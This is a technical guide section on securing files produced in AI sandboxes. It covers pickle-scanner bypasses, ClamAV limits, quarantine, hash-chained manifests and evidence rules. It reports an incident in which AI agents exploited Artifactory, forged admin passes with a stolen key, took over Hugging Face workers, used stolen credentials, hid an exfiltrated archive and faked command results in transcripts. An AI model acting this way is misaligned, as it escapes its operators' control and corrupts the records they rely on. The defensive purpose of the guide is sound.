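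Some attacks don't need a forbidden name. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested three attacks in which the victim also installs or downloads extra code. In the most effective one, this code replaces a module that scanners trust, so the pickle file needs to import only a permitted name. PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 3,000 harmful files. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged all of them, but also 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models.

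A malicious pickle file may add little risk for someone who installs an attacker's package, because the package has already let the attacker's code onto the machine. This argument is weaker for a coding agent, which can leave a model and a list of packages to install in the same project folder. The host then has to check both.

### Formats that hold only data

The host can avoid most of this by asking for a format that cannot call functions. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header with the name, number type, dimensions and position of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out. Independent security auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure.

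| | Pickle | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| What it can store | Almost any Python object | Named arrays of numbers |
| What loading does | Imports and calls functions | Reads numbers into memory |
| What else the user needs | The libraries that define the objects | The code that defines the model's structure |

The main inconvenience of safetensors is that the file doesn't include the model's structure. The user needs separate code to build an empty model before loading the numbers into it, and this code needs its own review. Some models also contain Python objects that can't be reduced to arrays. A safetensors copy is little help if the pickle file stays beside it, as often happens on Hugging Face. The agent should save in safetensors from the start, since converting a pickle file later usually means loading it.

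Users who need pickle can restrict the loader instead. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default permits only a short list of functions while it loads a model. The loader enforces the list itself, so attackers can't exploit differences between how a separate scanner and the loader interpret a file. Kellas and colleagues found that the list lacked functions needed by 219 of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and some libraries turn the restriction off to keep their models working.

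PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, while PyTorch's fixed allowlist loaded 157. But an allowlist relies on the permitted names referring to the original code. In the *ShadowPickle* test, PyTorch's restricted loader stopped only 39 of 1,000 harmful files when extra code had replaced a permitted module.

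### How general malware scanners work

PickleScan handles one family of formats, while general scanners such as ClamAV examine many. They use four main methods:

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known hashes | Compares the file's hash with those of known malware | The same malware with one byte changed |
| Byte patterns | Searches for sequences of bytes from known malware | Different code that does the same harm |
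| Heuristics | Looks for suspicious features, such as a program hidden in a picture | Harmful files that look ordinary |
| Trial execution | Runs the file in isolation and records what it does | Code that waits, detects the test or does something the recorder ignores |

Scanner developers try to make byte patterns harder to evade. According to *clamscan(1)*, the manual for ClamAV's command-line scanner, ClamAV converts scripts and web pages to a standard form before checking them, for example by removing extra spaces. Renaming the variables or rewriting the program can still defeat a pattern.

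Hashes and patterns work especially poorly on code that a model has just written, because both come from collected samples. A new script won't be among those samples, even if it does something as familiar as deleting a folder. A heuristic may not help either, since harmless clean-up scripts also delete folders.

General malware scanners can miss even an obvious attack in a file format they don't handle well. Pradhan and colleagues list results for a test model that openly called Python's function for running system commands. PickleScan detected it, but ClamAV and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, did not.

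Running a file to record what it does can detect malware that matches no known pattern, but only if the tool checks for the actions that the malware takes. ModelTracer loads a model and records its requests to the operating system. It detected 2,681 of the 3,000 files in the *ShadowPickle* test, but only 44 of the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues collected. It checked for programs starting, network connections and changes to file permissions, so it did not flag models that only read or wrote files.

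### Files over ClamAV's limits

Like unpackers, scanners need limits on size and time. By default, according to *clamd.conf(5)*, the manual for its background service, ClamAV skips files over 100 MB, scans at most 400 MB of data from one archive, follows 17 levels of nesting and stops after two minutes. Even with higher limits, it cannot scan a file larger than 2 GB.

By default, ClamAV does not warn about files that exceed its size or nesting limits. openSUSE, a Linux distribution, explains in a note added to the manual that ClamAV stops at the size limit and marks the file "OK". An attacker could therefore hide a harmful file by making it too large to scan. The AlertExceedsMax setting makes ClamAV report such files under a name that starts with Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded. openSUSE notes that a file reported this way isn't necessarily infected.

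The example in *Local virus scanning with ClamAV*, a developer guide for the British government's website GOV.UK, turns the setting on and raises the limits to 500 MB per file and 2,000 MB in total. By contrast, NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size* says that its storage systems release files over the size limit without a scan, even when the administrator has made scanning mandatory.

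ClamAV has a separate size limit for HTML files and doesn't scan one that is still larger than 8 MB after normalization. The manual doesn't list this limit among those that AlertExceedsMax covers. A generated dashboard with its data embedded in the page could exceed 8 MB, so a host should set its own HTML limit below that size or test how its version of ClamAV responds.

### Flaws in the scanner itself

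A malware scanner also parses the files it reads, and it handles far more formats than most programs. ClamAV (2025) announced on 18 June that a malformed PDF could make its parser write past the end of a block of memory (CVE-2025-20260), which could cause a crash or possibly run the attacker's code on the scanning machine. Versions 1.4.3 and 1.0.9 fixed the flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-20260* gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10 and reports that Cisco, which develops ClamAV, knew of no malicious use.

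The flaw affected only installations whose limits were at least 1,024 MB per file and 1,025 MB in total. Operators who raised both limits this high to avoid skipping large files therefore made the scanner vulnerable. GOV.UK's example limits meet only one of these conditions.

In March, ClamAV (2026) fixed another flaw, which let an HTML file crash the scanner. From July to November 2026, ClamAV (2026) announced three rounds of patches that fixed 25 numbered vulnerabilities, including one in code from 2004. The security company Trail of Bits found three of the 25 in collaboration with Anthropic.

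A malicious file could take over the scanner, so the scanner needs the same kind of isolated worker as a preview service. Since that worker has no network access, a separate program has to download new malware patterns for it. Starting a new scanner for each file is slow because it has to load all its patterns first. A host can keep one running and replace it regularly, but a file that takes it over could make it report later files as clean. Giving each customer a separate scanner limits this damage to that customer's files.

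### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service scans one million output files, of which 100 are harmful. The scanner detects 99% of the harmful files and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the others:

true alerts = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

share of alerts that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

The scanner misses only one harmful file, but about 50 of every 51 alerts are false. Harmless files are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts.

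These rates are optimistic for model scanners. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious models and flagged 16 of the 252 harmless ones, although one passage of their paper says it raised no false alarms. At ModelScan's rates, the same million files would produce 89 true alerts and about 63,500 false ones. Even its detection rate may be too favourable, because earlier scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models.

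The host can increase the share of alerts that are real by scanning only the formats most likely to be dangerous. If 10,000 of the million files are programs, archives or pickle files, and they include 90 of the harmful ones, the original rates give 89 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so almost two thirds of the alerts would be real. The other ten harmful files would go unscanned, so the host would need different checks for them, such as re-encoding pictures.

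A false alarm is also less disruptive for a generated file than for an email attachment, because the model can often produce the file again in a safer format. An employee needs to look only at the cases where this fails.

### Quarantine and the four results

When a file arrives from the sandbox, the host puts it in quarantine, which is storage that users and other programs cannot open. The file stays there until its checks are done. A scan can end in four ways, and the host should release the file in only one of them:

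| Result | Example | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The scan finished and found nothing | Releases the file if it passes the other checks |
| Harmful | The file matches known malware | Keeps it in quarantine and alerts the operator |
| Unscannable | The archive has a password or exceeds a limit | Withholds it and asks for a version it can scan |
| Error | The scanner crashed or ran out of time | Tries again with a new scanner, then withholds the file |

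JFrog also advises organisations to fail closed by removing a model if its scan fails for any reason. A service that did this and received PickleScan's errors would have stopped the attacks with a misleading extension or a damaged checksum even before PickleScan was fixed. Treating doubtful results the same way might also have stopped the blocklist bypass, because JFrog found that PickleScan labelled the file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". But this would also block good models, such as a harmless language model with over a million downloads that received a similar warning from Hugging Face's scanner.

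ClamAV's command-line scanner returns 0 if it finds no virus, 1 if it finds one and 2 after an error, so these codes don't match the four results. By default, ClamAV counts files over the size limit as clean and doesn't warn about encrypted archives. The operator can change each default with a separate setting, but the host then has to read the name of each finding to tell an unscannable file from a harmful one. If a user wants a password-protected archive, the host can scan the contents and then encrypt them itself.

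An outdated scanner can also report new malware as clean. ClamAV can return an error if its patterns are older than a chosen number of days, but this option is off by default.

The quarantine folder needs protection too. In July 2026, ClamAV strengthened its quarantine functions because anyone who could change an unsafely configured folder could redirect a file while ClamAV was moving or deleting it. Only the host should be able to write to the folder, and the host must release the same bytes that it scanned (see the next section).

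Failing closed leaves users without files while the scanner is down. The host can reduce this disruption by still delivering formats that don't need a malware scan, such as charts it has re-encoded.

### Scanning a file that will open in isolation

If an isolated worker opens a file, malware inside it can do little harm. Isolation works against new malware, while scanners mostly detect malware that is already known. Scanning also adds delay, false alarms and another set of vulnerable parsers, so it is hard to justify for a preview that the host displays in isolation and then deletes.

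There is more reason to scan files that users download. The host's isolation ends when a user loads a model on a company server or sends an archive to a client, so a scan before the download may be the last chance to find known malware. Scanning is especially useful if the code in the sandbox has copied files from the web or installed third-party packages, because those files may already be in a scanner's malware database. An alert can also prompt the operator to examine the session's other files.

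A host can show an isolated preview immediately and hold the download until the scan finishes. The user can read a report or look at a chart during the wait, and a slow scan delays only users who want the file itself.

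## Hashing files as evidence

A clean scan result is only useful if the user receives the same file that the scanner read. The host can confirm this by comparing hashes. An investigator can use the same hashes months later to check whether a file has changed since the host received it.

### What SHA-256 guarantees

SHA-256 is the usual function for hashing files as evidence. It turns a file of almost any size into 256 bits, which programs normally display as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same value, and even a small change gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

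There are more possible files than hash values, so some files must share a hash, which is called a collision. Nobody has published a collision for SHA-256, and finding one by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 11 billion years at 10^21 attempts per second. Creating a file that matches the hash of an existing one would take far longer.

If two files have the same SHA-256 value, the host can therefore treat them as identical. The match doesn't make either file safe.

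### Why MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer enough

Many tools still offer two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary computer can now make one in seconds. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, used a Microsoft certificate forged with an MD5 collision. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 value. Leurent and Peyrin went further in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), producing a collision between two files whose beginnings they could choose freely. They estimated the cost at about $45,000. NIST, the US standards institute, plans to retire SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

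Collisions are a particular problem for output files because code in the sandbox can create both colliding files. An attacker could submit a harmless file for checking and later swap in a harmful one with the same MD5 value.

MD5 still detects accidental damage, such as a download that lost some bytes, and creating a file that matches the MD5 value of somebody else's file is still impractical. But the host cannot determine who prepared a file, and SHA-256 takes little more time, since a modern processor can hash hundreds of megabytes per second.

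### Releasing the bytes that passed the checks

A file's name doesn't guarantee its contents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages to their sandboxes (CVE-2026-66384). OpenAI reports that they made Artifactory fetch a container image (the packaged files used to start a container) from an account they controlled and store it under the name of a trusted image. Programs requesting the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A program that instead requested the image by a SHA-256 hash recorded before the attack would have rejected the substitute.

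A host can apply the same principle to output files:

1. It copies the file from the sandbox into quarantine and computes the hash from the bytes it copies.
2. It runs every check on that copy and stores the hash with each result.
3. Before release, it computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the results.
4. It sends the bytes it has just compared, without opening the file by name again.

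If the host reopened the file after the comparison, another program could have replaced it in the meantime, as with the symbolic links in the coding tools. For files too large to keep in memory, the host can use write-once storage.

Hashes also help when a check was wrong. If a scanner flags a file as malware a week after its release, the host can search its records for the file's hash and warn everyone who received a copy.

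### Why the host should hash a file on arrival

The host should compute the hash outside the sandbox, because a program inside could report the hash of a harmless file and deliver a different one. The program could also change a file after hashing it, as Park's background script could have done with documents in ChatGPT's container.

A file should be hashed before any conversion or cleaning, because those steps can remove what an investigator needs. For example, someone who has only a re-encoded chart cannot tell whether the original had a script hidden in a comment.

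The converted file needs its own hash because its bytes differ from the original's. The host can't rely on repeating the conversion later to get the same hash, since many converters write the current time or a random identifier into each new file. The host should hash both an archive and every file unpacked from it.

### A manifest for one run

A manifest is a list of the files from one run with their hashes, sizes, types and check results. Suppose the sandbox produces a sales workbook and the host converts it to a PDF for the preview. The manifest could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

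| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| File | sales.xlsx | sales.pdf |
| Origin | Sandbox run 4182 | Converted from the file with hash 7c1e…a9 |
| Time of hashing | 5 October 2026, 09:14:02 UTC | 5 October 2026, 09:14:09 UTC |
| Size | 48,212 bytes | 131,904 bytes |
| Type after parsing | XLSX | PDF |
| SHA-256 | 7c1e…a9 | b04a…3f |
| Tool | None | Converter, version and settings |
| Checks | No macros, only permitted formulas | No scripts or attached files |
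| Decision | Released for download | Released as a preview |

Entry 2 includes the workbook's hash, so an investigator can trace the PDF back to its source. The checks should also list the version of each tool and the date of the scanner's malware patterns. Without these, nobody can tell whether a "clean" result came from a current scanner or an outdated one.

If the host scans the workbook again later, it should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged, so that the manifest still shows what information the host had when it released the file.

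### Chaining the entries

Anyone who can edit the manifest can change a check result, and the file's own hash will still match. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by including each entry's predecessor in its hash:

H(n) = SHA-256(H(n-1) joined to entry n)

H(0) is a fixed starting value, such as the hash of the run's number. Every hash has the same length, so a program can find where the previous hash ends and the entry begins. The host must write the fields in a fixed order, because the same information in a different order would give a different hash.

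Suppose a third entry records that the user downloaded the workbook. An employee later discovers that the workbook contained a macro and changes entry 1 to say that the host had withheld it. The chain values below are invented too:

| Entry | Chain value before the change | Chain value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, workbook | H(1) = 5d20…c1 | H(1) = e91b…70 |
| 2, PDF | H(2) = 83f7…0e | H(2) = 0c46…d8 |
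| 3, download | H(3) = 1ab9…54 | H(3) = 77d2…9b |

The chain values for entries 2 and 3 have changed, even though the entries themselves have not, because each calculation includes the previous value. An auditor who has the old H(3) can see that someone changed the log, but also needs the earlier values to find the altered entry.

### Protecting the last value

The chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it. The employee can change entry 1 and recompute all three values in a fraction of a second, and the new log will be consistent. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

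The last value therefore needs protection that the log's owner cannot undo alone:

| Protection | What it shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Someone with the private key approved the value | An intruder steals the key and signs a false log |
| Timestamp from an outside service | The value existed by a certain time | Someone changes the log before requesting the timestamp |
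| Copy stored elsewhere | The log had this last value when the host sent the copy | The same person controls both places |

Stolen signing keys are a realistic danger. OpenAI's agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator passes, and forged a pass with it. A log's signing key should therefore be on a separate machine that neither the sandbox nor the programs reading its files can reach.

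A signature also can't show on its own that someone has shortened a log, because an old signature is still valid for the shorter version. Each signed value should include the number of entries and the time, and the host should send one at regular intervals. If the host sends a value every minute, an auditor will notice when the log ends hours before the last value sent. An intruder could still rewrite entries added since that value.

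Timestamp services receive only the hash, so the operator doesn't have to show them any files. Small operators can get much of the benefit by sending the last hash to a storage account run by another company and set to prevent deletion.

### Logs recovered from a machine the agents controlled

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the July intrusion partly from evidence the intruding agents could have changed. The agents had worked from a customer's container at the cloud company Modal, where they had administrator rights. In the summary quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face says it recovered some of their logs from this container while trying to stop the intrusion. It then matched the commands with records from its own systems. The reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

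A hash computed when Hugging Face copied the logs would let others verify that nobody changed them afterwards, but it would not detect changes the agents had made before that. For the earlier period, the match with Hugging Face's own records is better evidence, because the agents would have had to alter both sets consistently to hide a change. The agents had also taken over 41 of the workers, so the strongest evidence is records from machines they never controlled.

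OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Companies can similarly compare file hashes to learn whether they hold the same malicious file, without sending it to each other, but this works only for exact copies. The agents split one 16 MB archive into five encrypted parts before uploading it, so none of the parts' hashes would have matched the original's.

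### Three visits to see the records

Outside investigators had trouble establishing whether they had all the relevant records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

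| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Test for missing records |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little time for a firm conclusion |
| 5 to 6 August | The same set of about 285 | Found the authors of 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | Identified the likely agent behind 99 of 100 sampled messages |

OpenAI selected most of the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that those transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set came from a simpler search for every agent that used the main message board, and it covered slightly more than 90% of the activity there. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because a container reset.

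Hashing from the beginning would have solved some of these problems:

| Problem | What early hashes would have added | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The first transcripts were a selection | A chained list of all runs would have shown how many were missing | Whether the list included every run |
| Most actions had no exact time | Timestamped entries would have fixed their order more precisely | What happened between two entries |
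| OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights | Hashes of earlier copies would have revealed later changes | Messages deleted before the first copy |
| Agents had faked the results of some commands | Proof that nobody edited the transcripts after the host recorded them | Whether the recorded results were true |

Wijk and colleagues found faked results in at least 96 transcripts. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed REAL, but the transcript shows SPOOFTEST. Agents had found a way to replace part of the system that ran their commands. A host that hashed this transcript immediately would have had a valid hash of a false record. To detect the fake, the host would have needed a separate record of which programs ran, made where the agents couldn't tamper with it.

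The agents on the message board wrote their messages as folder names, so a program that hashed only file contents would have recorded none of them. A manifest of a whole storage system has to include names and empty folders.

Hashes can't identify a file's author either. The agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials, so a manifest listing the account behind an upload could have pointed to an innocent user. A digital signature shows which key signed the file, but keys can be stolen too.

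### Correct files from harmful programs

A manifest of output files can also miss harm that happened while the code was creating them. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this problem, prompted by a real case. Someone uploaded to Hugging Face a copy of OpenAI's tool for removing personal information from text, and the copy also loaded software for stealing data.

In each trial, an agent had to complete an ordinary task, such as redacting a document or converting a table, and could choose among three programs with similar names. All three produced the same output, but one also had a forbidden side effect. Depending on the task, it sent data to another program, wrote outside its folder or read an unrelated file. The agent could inspect the code before choosing. The researchers checked in advance that the outputs matched and that only one program had the side effect.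 During the trial, a separate log recorded which program ran and what it did.

The full study had 7,549 trials. In the first experiment, with four models, every output was correct. The agents still ran the harmful program in 27 of 60 trials when it was first in the list, though never when it was second or third. A larger experiment with 20 models gave these results:

| Situation | Trials in which the agent ran the harmful program |
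|---|---|
| Harmful program listed first | 162 of 500 |
| Harmful program listed second or third | 5 of 1,000 |
| All positions together | 167 of 1,500 |
| Only the harmful program available, seven models that had never chosen it before | 55 of 175 |

The last row suggests that those seven models had often avoided harm because a better program was available. Comparing all three programs before choosing also reduced failures, from 27 to 0 in the 60 trials with the harmful program listed first. In another experiment that sometimes hid the harmful line in an imported file, failures fell from 34 to 9 in 216 trials.

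The researchers also prove that no check limited to the request, the input and the output can detect the problem. If all three are identical in a harmless run and a harmful one, the checker has the same information in both cases, so it will call each run harmful with the same probability. If both runs are equally likely, it will be right half the time. Comparing hashes of the output can't help, because the hashes are identical too.

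The failure rates come from a test that always included a harmful program among the choices, so they don't measure how often agents will encounter one in practice. The proof doesn't depend on those rates.

The host should add the hashes of the script, its packages and the container image to the manifest. It should also record, from outside the container, network connections, opened files and started programs. If a package later turns out to be malicious, the host can find every run that used it, including runs whose output files were harmless.

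### Guidance from NIST and ISO

Forensic standards combine hashes with records of how people handled the evidence. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006) recommends prioritising data by its likely value, how soon it may disappear and the effort needed to collect it. It also advises investigators to verify each copy with a hash, work on the copy and record everyone who handles the original. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) recommends that organisations preserve the integrity and origin of incident data, as well as the records of their investigation.

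The standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. Under the standard, investigators should verify copies with a reliable method and document what they did so that others can assess it. If they cannot fully verify a copy, for example because the system is still running and changing, they must be able to justify the method they used.

Many operators delete a sandbox soon after a run, so the host has to collect the sandbox's files and logs first. Repairs after an incident can also destroy evidence. OpenAI reinstalled compromised machines on 20 July, which normally overwrites the old system. Responders should copy and hash the disk before reinstalling, unless waiting would let an intruder do more damage. In that case, they can disconnect the machine from the network and copy the disk afterwards.

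### The duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes a limited duty to preserve evidence. Under *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, a provider of a high-risk AI system must investigate a serious incident after reporting it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the normal reporting deadline as 15 days after the provider learns of a serious incident. The deadline is 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

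*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that amendments in force since 27 July delayed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

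An assistant that draws sales charts would not normally count as high-risk, but a system that ranks job applicants and saves the ranking in a spreadsheet could. Article 73 protects the AI system from changes but doesn't mention its output files. The original Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. A manifest could be part of those logs, but the Act doesn't require operators to hash files or chain the entries.

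### When a user asks for deletion

Output files often contain personal data, such as the names in a customer list. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally allows companies to keep such data only as long as they need it, and people can ask for its deletion. A company may keep what it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty, but this doesn't justify storing every user's files indefinitely in case one becomes evidence.

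Chaining hashes instead of file contents makes deletion easier. The host can delete the example workbook, and all the chain values will still match. If the user kept a copy, an investigator can still compare it with the hash.

The hash that remains after a file is deleted can reveal personal data if the file is easy to guess. Suppose a clinic's letters differ only in the patient's name and one of 20 diagnoses. Someone who knows the wording and the name can create all 20 versions and see which one matches the hash. To prevent this, the host can generate a long random value for each file, join it to the file's hash and put only the hash of the result in the chain. When it deletes the file, it also deletes the random value and the plain hash, including any copies in its backups. Nobody can then use the chain to test guesses or to verify a surviving copy.

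File names need the same treatment, because a name such as "Anna Schmidt dismissal.docx" is personal data. The host can keep names and other details in a separate record and include only a protected hash of that record in the chain.

How long to keep a file should depend on its check results. The host can delete an ordinary chart when the user does, but keep a file that failed a malware check until the investigation is over. Someone should decide in advance who can extend that period and when to review it, or the file may be kept indefinitely.

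### Storing harmful originals

If the host keeps a harmful file as evidence, it has to make sure nobody opens the file by accident. Preview services, search indexes and backup programs may read new files automatically, and antivirus software may delete the evidence. The host should therefore encrypt the file, give it a neutral name without an extension, and store it separately from users' files and ordinary backups. It should compute the hash before encrypting the file, because the encrypted version has a different hash.

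Only a few people should have access to the storage, and they should work on a copy on an isolated machine with no network connection. The log should record each access. If the file contains stolen passwords, the operator should have the owners change them immediately, because encrypting the file won't protect them if someone else already has a copy.

Sending evidence to an outside AI service creates another risk. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its log analysis, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands. It then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. But an organisation has to set up and test such a model before it needs one.

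Harmful files may influence the model that analyses them. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its account did not make clear that a disguised change to a private Hugging Face repository was malicious. A model used for analysis should therefore have read-only access to the evidence, and investigators should check its important claims against the original records.
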